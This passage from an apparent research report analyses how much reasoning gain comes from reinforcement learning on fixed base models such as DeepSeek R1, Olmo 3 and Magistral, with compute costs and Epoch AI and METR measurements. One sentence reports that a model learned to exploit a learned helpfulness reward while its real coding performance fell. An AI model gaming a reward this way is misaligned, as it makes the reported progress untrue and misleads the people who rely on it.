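In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, discarding the second-stage model's weights and keeping only the solutions it had written. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME without any reinforcement learning. The training set came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text in V3-Base's pretraining. Most of R1's mathematical ability thus came by distillation from a teacher that DeepSeek had made from the same base model. This is encouraging for a pretraining-free loop, because it means that a developer can transfer the gains from one round of reinforcement learning to a fresh copy of the base model with little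 compute and little loss.

Guo and colleagues describe the last stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal. That fits the 1.7-point rise on AIME but not the Codeforces rating, which rose by 283, more than in any earlier stage. The main improvements were in Arena-Hard and other tests of user preference. In one experiment, the model learned to exploit the learned helpfulness reward, a known problem with such rewards, so the reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell.

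R1 scored four points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and nine points lower on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. R1's extra training stages mainly made its output more readable and improved its ability to follow instructions and write code.

By DeepSeek's figures, R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1. It scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.9%. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, 71.5% to 75.7%. R1 scored 41 points higher than the V3 chat model on AIME, but only seven points higher on SWE-bench Verified and four on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek says it had very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering and expected the next version to do better.

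### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained both models on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and R1 took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Creating the supervised fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

R1-Zero used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3-Base's pretraining, and the whole R1 project used 5.5%. In their 2025 study of how reinforcement learning scales, Khatri and colleagues give 3.75%. Rounding R1-Zero's total to 100,000 GPU-hours and leaving out R1's later stages produces the same figure.

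Before DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, Epoch AI estimated the share at about 20%, using assumptions about the number and length of the answers. That estimate now looks too high. To do 20% of the pretraining computation in 147,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to work more than three times as fast as they did in pretraining. Chips usually run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of the time generating answers one token at a time.

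The $294,000 covers only the successful runs. It excludes V3-Base, which would have cost about $5.3 million at the same hourly rate, and the search for a method that worked. DeepSeek first tried a model with 30 billion weights on older chips. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible solutions as a chess program does, but abandoned both. An AI system trying to improve its successors would also incur the cost of failures like these, so the published figure is a lower bound on the cost of one cycle.

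The month between the releases of V3 and R1 also understates how long the work took. The final training took less than two weeks, but the work behind it took at least four months. DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning of this kind on a small mathematics model before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024.

### How clean was V3-Base?

R1-Zero and R1 share a fixed base model, V3-Base. It is unclear whether V3-Base had already learned to reason from the output of other companies' models. If it had, less of R1-Zero's and R1's reasoning ability would be due to reinforcement learning.

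DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned indirectly from answers written by OpenAI models in its pretraining text. It says in the supplementary information that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It also says that all the text in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, came from web crawling, and that it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated text in this phase. If so, V3-Base was not deliberately mid-trained on synthetic reasoning.

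The Nature reviewers also questioned DeepSeek about training on its rivals' output. The company replied that R1's success did not depend on it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

Some evidence besides DeepSeek's word supports this. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so its pretraining text could contain answers from GPT-4o and older models but not from o1. DeepSeek also ran a control on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own chat version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a base model that was not trained on text from a reasoning model like o1. However, the gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's, and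 DeepSeek compared the result with a chat model instead of the base, so the control does not establish how much V3-Base's data contributed.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because DeepSeek has released V3-Base's weights but not its training text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives the company zero for disclosing its web crawling. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, which presents a published commentary on the Nature paper, objects that the training data is described unclearly and that the work is hard to reproduce.

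The answers from an early R1-type model went only into the V3 chat model, so they cannot have affected V3-Base or R1-Zero. Because the chat model was trained on them, R1's 41-point lead over it on AIME understates the total gain. R1 is less isolated from these answers than R1-Zero, since DeepSeek used the chat model to tidy R1's cold-start examples and reused part of the chat model's training data.

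Test questions may also have leaked into the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed any passage that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It took its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases, and AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's cut-off, so paraphrased questions from that exam could have remained in the pretraining text.

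AIME 2025 is a better test because it was held in February 2025, after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, or 75%, five points below its AIME 2024 score. The V3 chat model solved 3.3, or 22%, a fall of 17 points. R1's lead over V3 therefore grew from 41 points to 53 on questions that could not have been in either model's training data. Exams vary in difficulty from year to year, but leaked questions do not explain the jump.

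### R1-0528: a second jump

On 28 May 2025, four months after R1, DeepSeek released an update called R1-0528. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that DeepSeek credited the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training. NVIDIA's developer page for the model, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, names DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base model. The Decoder reported that the architecture had not changed, which is weaker evidence because a newly pretrained model could have the same architecture. R1-0528 very probably used the same base as R1, but DeepSeek has not published a training report for it like the one for R1.

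| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| Tokens per AIME question | 12,000 | 23,000 |

The first two rows come from VentureBeat and the next three from Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, which reproduces DeepSeek's results. R1's 70% on AIME 2025 is lower than the 75% above, probably because the 75% covers only one of that year's two exams.

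Scores again rose most in mathematics, programming and hard science questions, this time by 10 to 18 points. Broad knowledge scores hardly changed, and factual recall fell slightly. The large gain from a second round of post-training on the same base model is direct evidence that R1 had not reached the limit of what post-training could achieve with V3-Base. However, this is only one additional round, and DeepSeek has not disclosed how much compute it used.

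DeepSeek attributes the AIME gain to deeper thinking and points to the near-doubling of tokens per question. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using more compute at inference. The comparison may also slightly favour the new model, because DeepSeek let R1-0528 generate up to 64,000 tokens per answer but capped R1 at 32,768 in its original tests. Three of R1's scores in the table are identical to those in the original report, so DeepSeek probably reused them instead of retesting R1 at the higher limit.

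*DeepSeek-R1* includes a test on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers uses more tokens in total than R1 does but barely raised the score, so simply generating more text was not enough to close the gap. R1 can notice a mistake and go back, but answers generated separately cannot build on one another. Because GPT-4o has a different base model, giving V3-Base the same number of tokens as R1 would be a fairer test of what the training added, but DeepSeek did not report one.

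### Distillation against reinforcement learning on a 32B model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach R1's level by the same method. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion weights, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. Separately, it fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning.

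| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. Reinforcement learning only brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME. The comparison was unequal, because the distilled model benefited from all the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had done on a model about 20 times as large. DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved its distilled models, so a developer with access to a stronger teacher does best to use both methods.

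After about the same number of training steps, V3-Base reached 77.9% on AIME and the 32B model reached 47.0%. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7B model and a 16B model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The result for Qwen2-Math-7B is an exception, perhaps because Alibaba had specialised that model in mathematics, and it suggests that the content of pretraining matters as well as its scale.

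DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current limits of AI "may still require more powerful base models" and more reinforcement learning. Its results support this. Reinforcement learning on V3-Base was cheap and quick, but the size of the gain depended on a pretraining run that cost about 18 times as much as everything that followed.

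## Other releases in which the base model is known or likely

Five releases besides DeepSeek's have a named starting model, though in two cases the developer pretrained that model further before reinforcement learning. The table starts with the firmest evidence of a shared base. Most of the figures come from the developers' reports: *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), *Magistral* (2025), *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The Phi-4 row relies on Epoch AI.

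| Release | Starting model | Training added | Outputs of a stronger model? | Scores | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Allen Institute for AI, late 2025) | Olmo 3 Base, with public weights for every stage | SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 32B | AIME 2025: 66.2% after SFT, 78.1% at the end | About 113,000 GPU-hours for the last part of the run |
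| Magistral Medium (Mistral, June 2025) | Mistral Medium 3 Instruct | Reinforcement learning | No | AIME 2025: 21.2% before, 64.9% after | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | Phi-4 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Yes: o3-mini | – | Under 10²⁰ operations |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, compressed and pretrained further | SFT, reinforcement learning | Yes: mainly DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025: 0% before, 60.4% after SFT, 72.5% at the end | 140,000 GPU-hours |
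| Composer 2 (Cursor, March 2026) | Kimi K2.5, pretrained further on code | SFT, reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | CursorBench: 36.0% before, 61.3% after | – |

A dash marks a missing figure.

### Magistral Medium: reinforcement learning without a teacher

Magistral Medium is the closest match to R1-Zero from another developer. Mistral, a French AI company, trained its existing chat model with a modified form of GRPO on about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, without using reasoning text from other reasoning models. Starting from a chat model hides how much the base model could already do, but it also removes a weakness of the R1-Zero comparison, because the chat model could already finish a solution and state its answer.

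Magistral Medium's gains were about as large as DeepSeek's. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024, from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, and by 11 points on GPQA. The model also gained 18 points on Aider-Polyglot, the code-editing test on which R1-Zero did badly. Its instruction-following score stayed at about 87%, so it probably kept the chat model's ability to produce edits in the required format.

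Much of the improvement came through longer answers. Mistral shifted the weights of a smaller, 24-billion-parameter model along the two main directions in which training had moved them, then measured each altered model's reward and answer length. Reward rose with the logarithm of length between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. As with GPT-4o, taking extra samples from the old model did not match the trained model's performance. A majority vote over 64 answers from Mistral Medium 3 scored 43.4% on AIME 2024, 30 points below a single answer from Magistral Medium.

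Training on mathematics also improved the model's coding, and training on code improved its mathematics. When Mistral trained the 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, its LiveCodeBench score rose by 15.6 points, compared with 20 points after training on code alone. Training on code alone raised its AIME score by 17.5 points, compared with 30.3 points for mathematics alone. Both subjects have checkable answers, so this is evidence of transfer between related skills, not of general improvement.

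Mistral also used one trained model to improve the training of another. It first filtered its mathematics problems with an older model, which could not solve many of the hard ones. It trained the 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems, then used that stronger model to filter the full collection again. This recovered difficult problems that a single pass would probably have discarded as unsolvable. People designed the procedure, but a loop in which models improve other models without pretraining would need many steps of this kind.

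Mistral disagrees with DeepSeek about whether small models benefit from reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 always beat one trained directly with reinforcement learning. Mistral's small model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone, 65.4% with SFT on Magistral Medium's solutions, and 70.7% with both. Reinforcement learning alone was better than SFT on GPQA but worse on LiveCodeBench. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Magistral Medium was a weaker teacher than R1, so its student had less to gain from SFT.

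### Olmo 3: what each stage added

The Allen Institute for AI released the weights, data and code for every stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can check what each stage contributed. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter base model for about 47 days and spent nearly all of that time on ordinary pretraining with 5.5 trillion tokens.

Mid-training took only a day and a half. The institute ran it twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the results. The data included worked instructions and written reasoning. This stage raised the base model's score on a suite of mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7 and its coding score from 29.8 to 39.7. A later stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, lowered the mathematics score by eight points. Given the size of the mid-training gains and the time they took, a developer who redid only that stage could change a base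 model substantially within days.

From this base, the institute made a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three steps.

1. **SFT.** The training set had about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote much of the reasoning for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for general chat and other subjects.
2. **Preference tuning.** The institute used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer in each pair, and a tiny model from the same family wrote the worse one.
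3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and chat. Programs checked most of the answers, while Qwen3 32B graded the chat.

The second step shows that the model had little left to gain from imitation. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version directly on Qwen3 32B's answers, and its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The average rose to 72.9 when they instead used each of those answers as the preferred one in a pair.

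The institute released the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 (750 steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
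| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model had most of its reasoning ability before reinforcement learning began. It scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 after SFT, and the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added less than one point to its score after DPO. Anyone who compared only the base and finished models could easily credit reinforcement learning with a gain that came mostly from imitating QwQ-32B and R1.

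The step from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1 is the cleanest measurement in this group of the effect of more reinforcement learning, because the institute made further passes over the same prompts with no new supervised stage in between. Scores rose by 5.6 points on AIME 2025, 4.1 on ZebraLogic and 3.8 on AIME 2024. The AIME 2024 gain is not noise, since scores on that benchmark typically vary by about half a point between repeated tests of the same model. LiveCodeBench did not change. GPQA fell by 1.4 points, which is within its usual variation, but AlpacaEval's five-point drop was larger than its usual variation.

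The largest jump is 20 points on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints, such as rules about the format of an answer. About 30,000 of the training prompts were exercises of this kind, and some of their constraints came from a training set made to accompany IFBench. The test's own constraints were new to the model, so it learned something transferable, but within a narrow skill that it had been trained on heavily.

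The extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is about 11% of the GPU-hours used to train the base model, according to the schedule Ettinger and colleagues give, but the extension ran for nearly half as long because it used less than a quarter as many GPUs. Most of the computation goes into generating long answers, and the part of the system that updates the weights spent about 75% of its time waiting for those answers. The institute stopped the extension because it ran short of compute, while scores were still rising.

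A second line of models from the same base shows how much the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the training before it. Olmo 3.1 Instruct is meant to answer directly, without a long chain of thought. It scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3% after DPO, and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. The last stage added 35 points, compared with seven for the Think model over its whole reinforcement learning run. Other training could have supplied at least some of this gain, because the Think model had reached 66.2% from the same base with supervised training alone.

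### Where a stronger model taught first

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from a model that Meta released in 2024, and it matched or beat R1 on most of the reasoning tests that Nvidia reported. Nvidia changed the model a great deal before reinforcement learning, so the large gain over Meta's model may not all come from post-training.

Nvidia first compressed Llama 3.1 405B Instruct to 253 billion weights by removing some components and shrinking others. To recover lost performance, it trained the smaller model on 65 billion tokens by distillation and another 88 billion by ordinary pretraining. The resulting model scored 80.4% on MATH-500, against 69.6% for the original, before any training on long reasoning. Nvidia then fine-tuned it on millions of worked solutions, many of them from R1. It used reinforcement learning only after this, mainly on science questions, followed by two short rounds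 for instruction-following and chat.

On AIME 2024, the original Llama scored 20.0%, the model after SFT 74.6%, and the finished model 80.8%, so everything after SFT accounts for about a tenth of the gain. On GPQA Diamond the three scores were 43.4%, 66.4% and 76.0%, and the share was about 30%. Even these shares may overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because Nvidia had SFT checkpoints with higher scores but chose an earlier one that led to better results after reinforcement learning.

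Reinforcement learning took the model past its teacher, R1. On GPQA Diamond, it was five points behind R1 after SFT and finished 4.5 points ahead. Nvidia argues that distillation alone could not have done this, because a model trained to imitate another tends not to surpass it. Olmo 3.1 Think shows a smaller version of the same effect, finishing seven points above Qwen3 32B, one of its teachers, on AIME 2025 but remaining far behind it on GPQA.

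The reinforcement learning stage took 140,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together. Epoch AI estimates that this was less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The percentage is low largely because Meta's pretraining run was so big.

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. It then ran 90 steps of reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each step used eight attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 46,000 graded answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain Phi-4, assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per answer.

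Such a small last stage cannot explain the whole gain, because SFT had already passed on much of what o3-mini had learned.

### Composer 2: one company's training on another's model

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a programming tool, released Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The release is close to a test of whether post-training is enough to make large gains. If it is, a company that has never pretrained a leading model should be able to make them on another company's model.

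Cursor changed the base model before reinforcement learning by continuing its pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, and adding a short round of SFT. It then ran reinforcement learning on software tasks in a close copy of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers repairs to public software in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% when Cursor ran both models in its own software. But Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in a different set-up, and measured against that score the gain would be only 0.7 points. Composer 2 is clearly better at the work Cursor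 trained it for, though part of that advantage probably comes from learning to use Cursor's particular tools.

Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining mattered. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of further pretraining on code, then put each through the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards at the end of reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush therefore presents lower pretraining loss as a cause of better results from reinforcement learning. Three copies of one small model are limited evidence, but the experiment varies the pretraining directly, which comparisons between finished products cannot do.

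Reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best score over several attempts at the same task. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve tasks it could not solve before, rather than only becoming more consistent.

According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute went into the Kimi base. This implies that Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Robinson's figure does not separate continued pretraining from reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to estimate the compute for reinforcement learning alone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same recipe, including the continued pretraining, for the next version, Composer 2.5.

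Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement for Composer 2. A developer found the name in an internal identifier, and Moonshot then confirmed that the model was built on Kimi in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Without that discovery, outsiders might have thought Cursor had built Composer 2 from scratch. Outsiders also can't be sure that two models share a base just because a company gives them similar names.

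### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4

People also often cite Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, as examples of progress on a fixed base. Neither developer's launch announcement named the checkpoint from which training started, so neither pair belongs in the table.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 at the same price as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits a model of similar size. But its knowledge cut-off is in late 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is in April 2024. As with the released o3, the later cut-off makes an unchanged base unlikely. Anthropic may have continued pretraining the old model or started a new one, and the cut-off is consistent with either.

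The evidence for a shared base is stronger for Grok 4, which probably used Grok 3's pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it attributed the model's gains to a very large increase in reinforcement learning and did not present it as the product of a new pretraining run. It is unknown whether xAI added a round of mid-training, a step that took less than two days at Olmo's scale.

### Gains by subject

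For four of the models, the developers' scores separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised training before it. The table gives the change in points from the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning to the finished model.

| Subject and test | Magistral Medium | Olmo 3.1 Instruct | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | +43.7 | +34.6 | +12.1 | +7.4 |
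| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +30.3 | +5.1 | +5.7 | +1.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | +11.2 | +0.7 | +9.6 | −0.9 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | +0.6 | +1.5 | +5.7 | +13.2 |

The developers used different versions of LiveCodeBench and IFEval, so small differences between columns mean little. In mathematics, the gap between the two left-hand columns and the two right-hand ones is much too large for version differences to explain. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Olmo 3.1 Think had already learned long reasoning from other companies' models, and reinforcement learning added 7 to 12 points. The other two models started with low scores and gained 35 to 44 points.

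Science scores rose by about ten points in two cases and did not improve in the others. Nvidia had aimed its reinforcement learning at science, while the Olmo training set had no science category. Instruction-following also improved mainly in the models whose developers trained for it. Outside mathematics and programming, the choice of training tasks therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of reinforcement learning.

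Of the five releases in the first table, only Magistral Medium relied on reinforcement learning alone. Three were also trained on a stronger model's outputs, and Cursor did more pretraining for the fifth. Frontier developers have no stronger model to copy, so Magistral Medium and R1-Zero are the best guides to what a first round of reinforcement learning can do for them. For a later round, the available examples are R1-0528, which gained 17.5 points on AIME 2025 through changes that DeepSeek has not fully described, and Olmo 3.1, which gained 5.6 points from a longer run on the same prompts.

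## Outside measurement: how large, fast and broad the gains were

Developers choose which test scores to publish, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by 27 points and the Codeforces rating rose by 865, but these numbers alone don't show which gain was larger. Outside researchers have tried to address both problems by testing many companies' models in the same way and converting the results into common units, such as pretraining compute or hours of human work.

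### How much pretraining the gain was worth

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. To estimate it, Epoch AI plots one company's ordinary models by pretraining compute and test score and fits an S-shaped curve. It finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, then divides that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model came from.

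On this curve, which uses invented round numbers, every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones).

| Pretraining compute, in units | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Suppose the ordinary model used 100 units and scores 50%, and its reasoning version scores 75%. The curve reaches 75% at 1,000 units, so the gain is 1,000/100 = 10. More generally, if a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by k, and the ordinary model lies on the curve, then:

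gain = 10^(log(odds after ÷ odds before) ÷ log k)

Epoch AI found a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation on hard competition problems from MATH and on a mock AIME exam, adding o1-preview, o3 and the step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. It thinks the gain on these tests was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use.

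Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nine times that is 3.4 × 10²⁶, which is less than the 5 × 10²⁶ it estimates for all of Grok 4's training in 2025. A developer could therefore have run the equivalent pretraining about a year later, at great expense. But Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores, because OpenAI has not disclosed the real one. If the gain calculation used that figure, then the gain, which was also estimated from test scores, depends on that inference.

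Small errors in a score also become large errors in the gain. In the example above, the gain would be 6 if the reasoning model scored 70% instead of 75%, and 18 if it scored 80%. The method breaks down near the top of the scale, where a score of 95% would give a gain of about 480.

Epoch AI calls several features of its own method "quite suspicious". One of them probably makes the estimates too low. Later models in a family had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve includes gains from both and overestimates the effect of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubled the odds in the example, the step from 50% to 75% would be equivalent to using 38 times as much compute. Other weaknesses push the estimates up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 probably had new or changed base models, so a better starting point could account for part of their gains. Test questions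 may also have leaked into the training data.

The releases with the best evidence of a shared base have no estimate, because Epoch AI had too few results from older DeepSeek models to fit a curve. The factor of 10 is a reasonable order of magnitude for mathematics and science tests, but it is too rough to support arguments that depend on whether the true number is 5 or 30.

### The same steps on a broader index

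The Epoch Capabilities Index covers far more models. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The best score among ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year between 2023 and early 2025.

| Step | Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | Probably the same | 128.8 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
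| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | The same | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| R1 to R1-0528 | Very probably the same | 139.7 | 142.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Probably the same pretraining | 139.1 | 146.9 | 7.8 |
| o1 to the released o3 | Probably different | 142.7 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | New and much larger | 128.8 | 137.6 | 8.8 |

The gain from GPT-4o to o1 equaled more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built the traditional way by pretraining a much larger model, came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower. This is the best available comparison of the two methods within one company. Reasoning training produced a clearly larger gain over GPT-4o with a small fraction of the training compute, though o1 uses far more compute on each answer.

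DeepSeek's gain was about half as large, at 6.6 points. This understates what DeepSeek added to V3-Base, because the index uses the V3 chat model as the baseline, and that model had already learned some reasoning from an early R1-type model. R1-0528 casts more doubt on the idea that repeated rounds keep producing gains. It gained 17.5 points on AIME 2025 but only 2.3 on the index, where the 90% intervals for the two versions of R1 overlap.

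The 4.4-point gain from o1 to o3 also looks modest beside OpenAI's headline scores. If the released o3 came from GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5, it gained 9.5 points over its starting model.

### How fast: time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The agents themselves are usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

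In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula. For a task that takes a person time t, a model with horizon h has this chance of success:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task and chooses the h and β that best fit its successes and failures.

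| Model | Horizon on original tasks, in minutes (confidence interval) | Horizon on revised tasks, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 (4–18) | 5–6 |
| o1-preview | 22 (12–41) | 19 |
| o1 | 39 (18–84) | 38 |
| o3 (released) | 91 (46–163) | 121 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 (9–34) | – |
| R1 | 27 (13–51) | – |
| R1-0528 | 31 (13–64) | – |

The middle column comes from Epoch AI's published copy of METR's data. The revision is METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and gives o3 an interval of 74 to 201 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the newest models' horizons by up to a quarter, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

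On the revised figures, the horizon grew about sixfold from GPT-4o to o1 and threefold from o1 to o3, or about twentyfold altogether. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. At the average pace since 2019, which METR puts at one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have grown a little more than threefold in that time.

The first step, from GPT-4o to o1, is less impressive than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a model that can do the 2-minute tasks is close to doing the 30-minute ones. Most of the first step lies in that range. The threefold increase from o1 to o3 lies above it, where longer tasks are harder for AI, so it is probably the greater achievement.

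METR's evidence rests on few tasks, though. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 samples between one and four hours in the data that METR used in 2025, and o3's horizon falls in that range. The measured horizon also depends on the software around the model. On the original tasks, METR measured 94 minutes for o3 with its old testing system and 78 with a new one, and GPT-4o dropped from 9 minutes to 6. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR also modified its agent software slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

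The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of people's attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The ratio between two models' horizons is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone.

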